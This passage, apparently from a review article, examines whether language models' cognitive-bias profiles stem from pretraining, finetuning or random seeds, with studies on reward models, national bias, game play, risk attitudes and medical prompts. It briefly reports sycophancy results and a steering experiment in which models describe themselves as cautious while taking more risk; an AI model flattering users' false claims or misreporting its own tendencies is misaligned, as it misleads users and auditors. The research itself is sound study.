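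The researchers finetuned each model on its own dataset and on the other model's. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters being trained. They computed a bias vector of 32 scores for each of the 12 resulting models, covering Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases, the certainty effect and belief bias.

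If pretraining determines the pattern, the six OLMo models should resemble one another, whichever dataset they trained on. If finetuning data determine it, the six Tulu-2 models should. To compare these groupings, Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is calculated for each model as:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average of s over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap completely. It is negative when models tend to be closer to the other group than to their own.

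| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 bias scores | OLMo and T5, separate scores for each scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By finetuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By an algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by pretrained model beats grouping by finetuning data in every column. An algorithm given only the scenario scores also separated OLMo models from T5 models, with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that finetuning adjusts how they appear.

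But a silhouette of 0.104 means the groups are very loose. On the 32 bias scores, two models with the same pretrained model were 1.183 apart on average, only about 11% closer than two with different ones (1.327). Finetuning data also had a detectable effect. In the scenario scores, grouping models by their finetuning data did better than at least 95% of random groupings.

The last column is a check on six models that other groups finetuned from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. It agrees with the main result, but six models are too few for a convincing test. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so a random grouping will match the correct one a tenth of the time.

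### The same recipe with different seeds

The scores for individual runs show how much chance matters. Each row below gives the scores of three runs of one recipe that differ only in random seed, followed by the score of the developers' own finetuned model.

| Recipe and bias | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Developers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2, framing | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
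| OLMo on Tulu-2, status quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| T5 on Flan, hindsight bias | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| T5 on Flan, in-group bias | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| T5 on Flan, endowment effect | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.10 |

Two of the three OLMo runs favoured change over the status quo, and the third favoured the status quo. All three scored between 0.45 and 0.46 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so testing only their general ability would not have revealed this difference.

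The published scores can also be used to correlate whole bias vectors between runs. For OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2, the three pairs of runs correlate at about 0.66, 0.56 and 0.43. For T5 finetuned on Flan, runs 2 and 3 correlate at about 0.58, but run 1 correlates at about −0.14 with each of them. Leaving out the endowment effect, where run 1 is most unusual, raises those two correlations to only 0.1 to 0.2. Run 1 therefore has a different fingerprint from the other two, although all three runs used the same pretrained model and the same data.

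The variation among the 12 models can be split into parts in the same way as the Birch and Cedar scores. Adding up the results over all 32 biases gives:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20% |
| Finetuning data | 13% |
| Particular combination of model and data | 11% |
| Random seed | 56% |

Even if only the seeds mattered, each of the first three rows would average about 9% by chance. The pretrained model matters more than the finetuning data, but random seeds account for 56% of the variation, more than everything else combined. Measurement error can't explain much of that share, because most scores are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03, and all the models answered the same prompts.

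Itzhak and colleagues argue that averaging over seeds reveals a stable pattern. The average of their three runs correlated with the developers' own finetuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They call these correlations strong, but the averages account for only 24% and 35% of the variation in the original models' scores (the squares of the correlations).

For OLMo, chance alone could explain the weak match. If pairs of runs correlate at about 0.55, the average of three runs should correlate with a fourth at about 0.66. The 95% interval around the observed 0.49 is about 0.17 to 0.72, which includes 0.66, so the developers' model could be a fourth run of much the same recipe.

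Averaging across training runs is the right way to find out what a recipe tends to produce, but people use a particular model, which usually comes from a single run. The chance effects of that run will repeat in every test until the developer trains the model again, so a tester who has only the released model can't tell them apart from the effects of the recipe.

### Which biases follow the pretrained model

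The averages over three seeds suggest that the answer differs from bias to bias.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends on the pretrained model, since it was strong in OLMo and weak in T5 after finetuning on either dataset. Belief bias on valid arguments was negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models. Itzhak and colleagues had chosen these two pretrained models partly because their finetuned versions already differed in this way, but the difference remained when they swapped the finetuning datasets.

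Loss aversion, by contrast, varies with the finetuning data. All six models trained on Tulu-2 had positive scores, while five of the six trained on Flan had negative ones and the sixth scored 0.01. Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its label) doesn't consistently follow either the pretrained model or the finetuning data. With 32 biases, a few such patterns could arise by chance. Still, if a developer changed only the finetuning data, some biases in a model's fingerprint might persist while others changed.

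### How far the result extends

"Pretrained model" in this experiment covers everything fixed before finetuning. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture (how a network's parts are arranged and connected) and training text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The researchers also didn't repeat the pretraining, which they considered too expensive, so nobody knows whether pretraining OLMo again on the same text would give it the same biases.

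The finetuning method may have biased the result towards pretraining as the source of the fingerprints. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85% of the original versions' improvement on MMLU, but lighter training could still leave more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place. The Llama and Mistral models were fully finetuned and gave a similar result, which partly answers this objection.

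The age of the models is a bigger problem. The largest has 11 billion parameters, and all of them predate the large-scale reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Alibaba made QwQ-32B by training Qwen2.5-32B to reason. In Knipper and colleagues' benchmark, framing affected QwQ-32B far less than it affected the ordinary finetuned model, even though both share a pretrained model. In the OLMo and T5 experiment, framing was the bias that followed the pretrained model most clearly.

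### Does the architecture explain the pattern?

*CogBias* (April 2026) suggests architecture as another possible source. It tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B and found that four groups of biases ranked in the same order of strength in all three, which it takes as a sign that the patterns do not come from one company's practices. Response biases, such as picking the first option in a list, were strongest, followed by information-processing biases, errors of judgment and social stereotypes.

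The order depends on how the researchers measured each group. For response biases, they counted how often a model chose the first option. For information processing, they counted how often its choice depended on which of two items came first. A model that ignored position would score 36.8% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

| Model | Chose the first option | Same, minus 36.8 | Choice depended on order |
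|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.0% | 42.2 | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 40.3 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.6% | 40.8 | 66.0% |

After an unbiased model's scores are subtracted, response bias is still the stronger of the two for GPT-4o mini but not for Llama or Qwen. According to the paper, the sizes aren't comparable across groups, which undermines any ranking of them.

Even if the three models really do share an order of biases, architecture need not be the cause, because they learned from similar kinds of text and their developers finetuned all of them to be assistants. *CogBias* attributes response biases, which rank highest, to training on human feedback, and suggests that safety training explains why stereotyping ranks lowest. Both explanations involve finetuning. *CogBias* acknowledges in an appendix that its evidence is correlational and that a causal claim would need models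 trained in different ways.

The researchers also looked for the biases inside Llama and Qwen. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut, did the same for prompts that warned against it, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, which they compared between models with cosine similarity:

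cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.01 between Llama and Qwen, which doesn't show that the two models represent biases differently. Separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the 500th activation in one model need not mean the same as the 500th in the other. Two models could therefore represent a bias in the same way and still score close to zero. A layer in these models has about 8,000 activations, and randomly chosen directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero.

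The researchers then subtracted a multiple of each direction from the model's activations while it was answering, a technique called steering. This cut bias scores by 26% to 32%, but random directions worked about as well, so the result is not good evidence that the learned directions encode the biases. At one steering strength, the learned direction lowered Llama's judgment score by 0.121 and random directions lowered it by 0.111. For Llama's response biases, random directions lowered the score slightly more (0.145 against 0.130). The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight comparisons.

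Steering may therefore reduce measured bias mainly by disrupting the model. In an early trial, strong steering removed all measured bias, but even moderate steering left the models unable to answer questions such as what the capital of France is. Even at the settings chosen to limit such damage, steering against judgment biases lowered Qwen's scores on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points. These results don't show which stage of training produced the biases.

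### Preferences that reward models inherit

Research on reward models gives stronger evidence that fingerprints come from pretraining. Reward models score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the scores can stand in for human judgment. But a reward model is usually made by finetuning a language model, and it can keep some of that model's preferences.

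*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same human choices. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the Llama version to forms of "freedom". Across the ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

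The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and the same human choices. The gap between the two shrank early in training and then levelled off. It took about 100,000 pairs of responses to largely remove it. They also trained versions based on Qwen, and the gap between these and the others remained even after 100,000 pairs.

Their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so this experiment alone can't show that the preferences came from pretraining. But the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to the words. The same difference also appeared in all 21 comparisons between finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters and included several minor releases. This is better evidence of a lasting family difference than most bias benchmarks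 provide, although it concerns one-word answers about values rather than errors of judgment.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps to explain how such differences persist. In the standard version, which penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here ∝ means the results are rescaled to sum to one, and β controls how strongly the reward counts. The probability after training still depends on the old probability, so the same reward multiplies two models' odds by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

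Strong finetuning can make a difference inherited from pretraining very hard to see on a benchmark without removing it. Suppose two pretrained models give a biased answer 60% and 30% of the time, and finetuning divides each model's odds of that answer by 20. The rates fall to about 7% and 2%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5, but the first model's odds of a biased answer are still 3.5 times the second's.

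If each company builds its reward model from its own pretrained model, the rewards will differ too, and pretraining will influence the finetuned model both directly and through the rewards. Training for reasoning often uses automatic checks instead, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Those checks don't come from a pretrained model, so pretraining should have less influence through the rewards in reasoning models.

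### National preferences that appear after finetuning

The best evidence for finetuning concerns bias for or against countries rather than cognitive bias. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared pretrained and finetuned versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers. They gave the models conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that any preference for one position or role would cancel out.

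Scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model favours China. Zero means no preference, and 2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. The results for the Chinese models with English prompts were:

| Model | Pretrained | Finetuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | 2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | 0.17 | +0.42 |
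| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western models moved away from it, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven moved in the direction associated with their developer's country. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM is hard to interpret because its supposedly pretrained version may already have had some finetuning.

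The change in Qwen is large, and the researchers confirmed it with other wordings. It also appeared with invented countries, where Qwen favoured one with a Chinese-sounding name. But when the researchers asked for one or two sentences of reasoning first, Qwen's final choices were almost evenly balanced between China and the other country.

Bladon and Bent also can't tell whether finetuning created the preference or made an existing one visible to their test. *Instructed to Bias* had the same problem. Some models' training text certainly contains the material needed to form such a preference. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several GPT and Claude models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. But a model can reproduce these phrases without favoring the views they express, and Qwen's pretrained version was close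 to neutral.

These findings are compatible with pretraining playing a larger role in cognitive biases. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to shape what their models say about politics, so they may include finetuning examples that address political questions directly. Few developers are likely to have decided how strongly their models should show the endowment effect. When finetuning doesn't change a bias, differences from pretraining and chance variation in the training run are more likely to remain visible.

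### What to expect from a new release

Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens to a fingerprint when a developer changes one stage of training and keeps the other.

| Main source of the fingerprint | Same pretrained model, new finetuning | New pretrained model, same finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Stays | Changes |
| Finetuning data and methods | Changes | Stays |
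| Chance during finetuning | Changes as much as between two runs of one recipe | Changes by the same amount |

The pretraining row combines two possible sources of a fingerprint, the training text and accidents of a single pretraining run. If the source is the text, a new model pretrained on mostly the same text should keep the fingerprint, and models from companies that use similar text should have similar fingerprints. If the source is accidents of the run, every new pretrained model will have a new fingerprint, even when the text is identical. Only repeated pretraining can distinguish these explanations, and a developer could start with small models to limit the cost.

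The OLMo and T5 results suggest that, for models of that kind, a release that keeps its predecessor's pretrained model should resemble that predecessor slightly more than an unrelated model does. Many individual scores should still change. The average standard deviation between seeds was about 0.10 for OLMo on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 on Flan. Two runs with a standard deviation of 0.10 will typically differ by √2 × 0.10, or 0.14, on a given bias, so a change of that size between two releases is not evidence that the developer changed anything on purpose.

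Finetuning probably influences current reasoning models more than it did the models in that experiment, but nobody has repeated the swap with reasoning models. If reinforcement learning pushes several companies' models towards the same correct answers, their scores on questions with correct answers should converge, even if their pretrained models differ. Differences from pretraining would then be easiest to find on questions where the reward doesn't favour a particular answer, such as how much risk to take on someone else's behalf.

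Outsiders often can't apply the table to commercial models, because companies don't always reveal whether a release uses a new pretrained model. Developers could make the comparison themselves. If a developer finetuned the same pretrained model three times with its final recipe and published all three bias vectors, readers could estimate how much of the change in the next release is more than chance.

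## What a fingerprint says about behaviour outside the test

Even a fingerprint that lasted across every release would be of little practical use if it appeared only on the benchmark. Researchers make three claims about fingerprints, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint identifies a model | A classifier names the source of new answers more often than chance |
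| It describes how the model tends to decide | The tendency recurs in repeated runs, new wordings and other situations of the same kind |
| It predicts what the model will do in use | Scores collected in advance match the model's decisions on a separate, realistic task |

A bias fingerprint may identify a model without predicting how it behaves outside the test, just as handwriting can identify the author of a letter without showing whether she is a cautious investor.

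### Recognising a model by its style

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how well software can tell which model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 responses from each model correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

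Much of the signal was in the choice of words. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words in every response, and the first word or word fragment alone gave an accuracy of about 50%. Content also mattered, since accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the responses.

Models can be easy to tell apart even when they make the same decisions. For example, two models could give the same answer to every anchoring question, but one of them might usually open with "Certainly!"

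Even a classifier that works from decisions can succeed because of a trivial difference. Suppose one model chooses the biased option 50% of the time and another 52%. A classifier that sees a single answer can identify its source at most 51% of the time. With 10,000 independent answers from the same model, it can be right about 98% of the time, because the share of biased answers then varies by only half a percentage point from sample to sample. A user would still hardly notice the difference between the two models.

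A recognisable style isn't permanent either. The classifier told the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B from the finetuned one with 96.8% accuracy. It told the finetuned 14B and 32B versions apart with only 63.1% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Doubling a model's size can evidently change its style less than finetuning does.

People who trace models also have different needs from those who test for bias. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, lists different system prompts, refusal policies and changes to the model itself among the things that can disrupt a behavioural fingerprint. A company trying to prove that someone copied its model needs a fingerprint that survives all of these, while someone who relies on a model's judgment needs to know about them because any of them could change its answers.

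### How models play a repeated game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of repeated games against ten standard strategies, including tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the prompt stated.

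Their "strategic fingerprint" is a model's four cooperation rates, one for each possible result of the previous round. The last two rows below come from a tournament in which most opponents were other language models.

| Model and chance of the match ending | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
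| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | no cases | no cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini, 10%, mostly other models | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%, mostly other models | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

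GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini after an opponent exploited it, and the two models moved in opposite directions when matches became very short. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected almost always, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves. Gemini's behaviour fits the incentives against an opponent that never forgives a defection. If c is the chance that the match continues after each round, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − c) points on average, and defecting throughout earns 5 + c/(1 − c). The two are equal when c is 0.5. In this tournament c was 0.25, so cooperating would earn 4 points and defecting 5.33.

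The evidence for a lasting difference between the companies is fairly good. OpenAI's model cooperated more often than Google's in all seven tournaments, two of which used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With a 10% chance of ending, OpenAI's older model cooperated 81% of the time and Google's 63%, while the newer models cooperated 88% and 85% of the time. The gap narrowed because Google's model rose by 22 percentage points. The older pair's results could have been used to predict which newer model would cooperate more, but not that the gap would nearly disappear.

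The fingerprint also depends on the opponents. GPT-4o mini's rate of forgiving an exploiter rose from 0.155 to 0.473 when it mostly faced other language models, although the chance of ending was still 10%. Some of the numbers come from very few cases. The 0.167 in the table, for example, is one cooperative move out of six. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.7 and Gemini at its default setting, so nobody knows how much the fingerprints would change in a second run.

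### Eighteen models and 21 prompts

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) covered many more traits, with far less evidence for each. It tested 18 models with 21 prompts on reasoning, knowledge of their own limits, personality and other traits. Claude Opus 4.1 graded the responses using written scoring rules. The larger models were similar in abstract reasoning but differed widely in sycophancy (going along with a user's false claims). On a scale where 1 is complete resistance to sycophancy, Grok-4 scored 0.25, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.00.

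The sycophancy score comes from two prompts. One asks for help with a drone flight over a flat Earth, and the other assumes that the Eiffel Tower was built as a military watchtower. Each response earns 0, 1 or 2 points, so a one-point change on one response moves a model's score by a quarter of the scale. The judge was one of the tested models and had a perfect score. Its verdicts may well be fair, but human graders or a second judge would have made them more convincing.

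The written profiles are even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote them from the scores, and it described Llama's score of 1.00 as "maximum sycophancy" when that score meant complete resistance. The personality types barely distinguished the models, since 16 of the 18 fell into one of two types. A model counted as "judging" rather than "perceiving" if it answered a request for a three-day travel plan with a daily schedule, which most people making that request would want.

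Pei and colleagues conclude that developers' choices in finetuning cause the differences in sycophancy. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't establish it, because the models also differ in pretraining and by chance.

### Caution in three applied tasks

A group led from the University of Florida has tested more directly whether a tendency carries over from one kind of decision to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a simulated drone through wind, assign urgency levels to patients and divide money among investments. In each task the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted its decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest, and fitted a curve for the expected decision E at each level of danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to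 1. The measure of risk attitude is the average height of that curve:

attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

If a model's expected decision falls evenly from 5 at no danger to 1 at the greatest danger, its attitude is 3. If the decision falls evenly from 4 to 1, its attitude is 2.5. The measure is meant to distinguish a model that underestimates danger from one that identifies the danger and accepts it.

Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. Sun, Min and colleagues report perfect agreement between the three rankings (Kendall's W = 1.00, p = 0.017), but only for the other five models. With Grok 4 included, the ranks they describe give a W of about 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10.

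The researchers had some reason to set Grok 4 aside, because its decisions on repeated identical cases were also the least consistent, and an attitude that isn't steady in one task can hardly carry over to another. But they kept Qwen3-Max, whose danger ratings in the drone task varied even more than Grok 4's. A user choosing a model also wouldn't know in advance which model would be the exception.

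The drone measure may also partly reflect skill. It counts a model as cautious if it often corrects for drift instead of flying forward, so a model that failed to notice the wind would look bold. The six models fell within a narrow part of the range set by 100 human participants, so their rank order could depend on small differences.

An October 2026 University of Florida news release, *AI with attitude?*, describes another paper by the group, due at the NeurIPS conference in December. According to the release, models' risk attitudes differed significantly before and after training on human feedback, and experts who read decision logs without knowing which model produced them often misjudged how risky the models were. If training on human feedback changes risk attitudes this much, a model's place in the order could change whenever its developer repeats that training.

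### What models say about themselves and what they do

Questionnaires are an easier way to profile a model, but its descriptions of itself are a poor guide to its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of 2,500 samples of their open-ended responses. The raters were 151 people and a group of language models, and the human and machine ratings correlated at 0.51. The self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, although for verbosity it was 0.40.

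More specific questions predict behaviour better in some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as turning over cards carefully in a card game. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and checked whether the settings that raised a stated intention also changed the behaviour to match. Within one conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 for tasks on honesty, sycophancy and risk, about as high as in people. For broad personality traits, it was below 0.1.

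Part of that agreement came from the questionnaire, because models tended to adopt a policy they had just rated. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the agreement disappeared for sycophancy but partly remained for honesty. Users rarely give a model a questionnaire before making a request, so the separate conversations are closer to ordinary use.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for the cause inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models' activations in the same way during questionnaires and two games. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. Both games reward going further until a sudden loss. The researchers built the steering directions from different materials and counted an effect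 only if it was clearly larger than the effect of random directions.

| Material behind the direction | Effect on questionnaire answers | Effect on choices in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or of a risk-taking person | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |

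Only the instructions regularly changed both. Much of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed these and other superficial cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

They also combined a direction that moves choices with one that moves questionnaire answers:

combined direction = (1 − β) × choice direction + s × β × questionnaire direction

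Here β sets how much the questionnaire direction counts, and s is 1 or −1. With s at −1, the models' answers and choices moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Such a model can describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risk, so an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would draw the wrong conclusion.

Bias benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because they record choices rather than self-descriptions. But in the same experiment, directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, even though both games are standard measures of risk-taking. If games this similar depend on largely separate directions, a model's choices between gambles may reveal little about how it would plan a budget.

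That inference is limited because the models are small and steering is an artificial intervention. Ordinary training may change several behaviours together, and Kocielnik, Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which finetuning on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. A direction can also be associated with a behaviour without controlling it. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), one internal direction in a Gemma model was associated with larger wagers, but steering either way along it did not change the median wager.

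### Biased prompts in medical questions

Medicine provides the clearest evidence that cues like those in bias benchmarks can matter in applied work. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports an experiment by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. Ten models answered 400 four-option questions, half with images, in the style of radiology board examinations. The models saw each question in a plain version and in versions with a confident expert-like statement, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a prominent but misleading fact.

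| Prompt | Accuracy, text questions | Accuracy, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Misleading fact (anchoring) | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Hint at the sophisticated answer | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Confident statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On image questions, the biased prompts pushed the models' accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the prompts must have drawn the models towards wrong answers instead of merely confusing them. The five models with built-in reasoning were more accurate overall, and the others lost more accuracy on image questions.

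Giving an expert's statement some weight can be reasonable, but doing so is dangerous if a hurried radiologist puts a mistaken assumption into a question. Examination questions also leave out much of clinical work, such as comparing earlier scans or asking a colleague. In 2024, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* added biased statements to 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4 resisted them well, while Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell sharply.

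These experiments measure how models respond to biased prompts in one kind of task. They don't show that a fingerprint from another test would have predicted the results. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) seems to come closer. Simulated patients suggested a wrong diagnosis, and the models that lost more accuracy also had a larger share of errors that agreed with the patient, with a correlation of 0.97 across six models.

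Both numbers come from the same answers, though, and arithmetic alone would make them rise together. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time without the patient's suggestion, and a third of those errors match the suggestion by chance. If the suggestion adds 8 percentage points of matching errors, the share of errors that match it is (10 + 8)/38, or 47%. If it adds 39 points, the share is (10 + 39)/69, or 71%. A high correlation was therefore almost inevitable, and it isn't evidence that one test predicts another.

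### The study that is missing

No published study seems to have correlated models' scores on a cognitive-bias benchmark with their behaviour on a separate applied task. *CogBias* warns that the biases it measured could distort medical triage and financial forecasts, but it infers this from the benchmark scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared questionnaire scores with behaviour on applied tasks and found that the scores did not predict it, but the questionnaires covered prejudice and morality rather than cognitive biases.

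The closest positive evidence comes from *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), which studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. The added caution also affected their economic forecasts. Training can therefore change both choices between gambles and applied work, but this does not establish that a model's score on the gambles predicts its forecasts.

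A direct test could use anchoring. Researchers would first score many models on a published anchoring benchmark. They would then give each model the files of finished building projects, whose true costs are known, and ask it to estimate the final cost with and without a sentence about the price of an unrelated project. The applied task should look like real work. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that earlier behavioural checks often used unvalidated items or tasks that closely resembled questionnaires.

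The number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level is roughly:

n = 3 + (2.8 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

A study needs about 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5. Measurement error raises that number. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and the applied task 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.37, and the study will need about 54 models. In practice it would need more, because closely related models provide less information than independent ones.

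The researchers would also have to allow for general ability, because capable models may do well on both tests. Suppose anchoring on the benchmark and in the project files correlate at 0.50, and general ability correlates with them at −0.7 and −0.6. The correlation that remains among models of equal ability is:

(0.50 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)] = 0.14

In that case, a general test of knowledge would predict anchoring in the project files better than the anchoring benchmark does. The anchoring score should also predict that anchoring better than the model's framing score does. Otherwise the anchoring score measures something broader, such as how easily any cue sways the model.

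### Uses that don't need the missing study

A hospital or company can screen a fixed snapshot for one task without a fingerprint, by running matched prompts on its own cases and counting how often the cue changes the decision. If the decision changes in none of 300 independent cases, the true rate is probably below 1% (the usual upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases). The result holds for that snapshot, those settings and cases of that kind.

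Prompts can be compared just as directly. In the radiology experiment, the researchers separately tested an instruction to look for misleading cues and an example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer. The instruction helped more on text questions (a gain of 5.6 percentage points against 4.0), and the example helped more on image questions (24.9 against 15.8), so the better prompt depended on the type of question even within one examination. Neither prompt restored the original accuracy.

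Ranking models is reasonable when they all do the task the user cares about, under the same conditions and with enough cases to tell them apart. A general ranking from least to most biased has much weaker support. The Florida results suggest that the order of models by caution can carry over between tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest of the six models as a drone pilot, even though its triage decisions looked careful.

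The claim that a model's fingerprint can forecast its successor's biases has the least support. A researcher could test it by using the fingerprint to predict the successor's bias scores, publishing the predictions before the release and checking them afterwards. To show that the fingerprint adds anything to the forecast, the predictions would have to be closer to the new model's scores than the average scores of recent models of similar ability from other companies.
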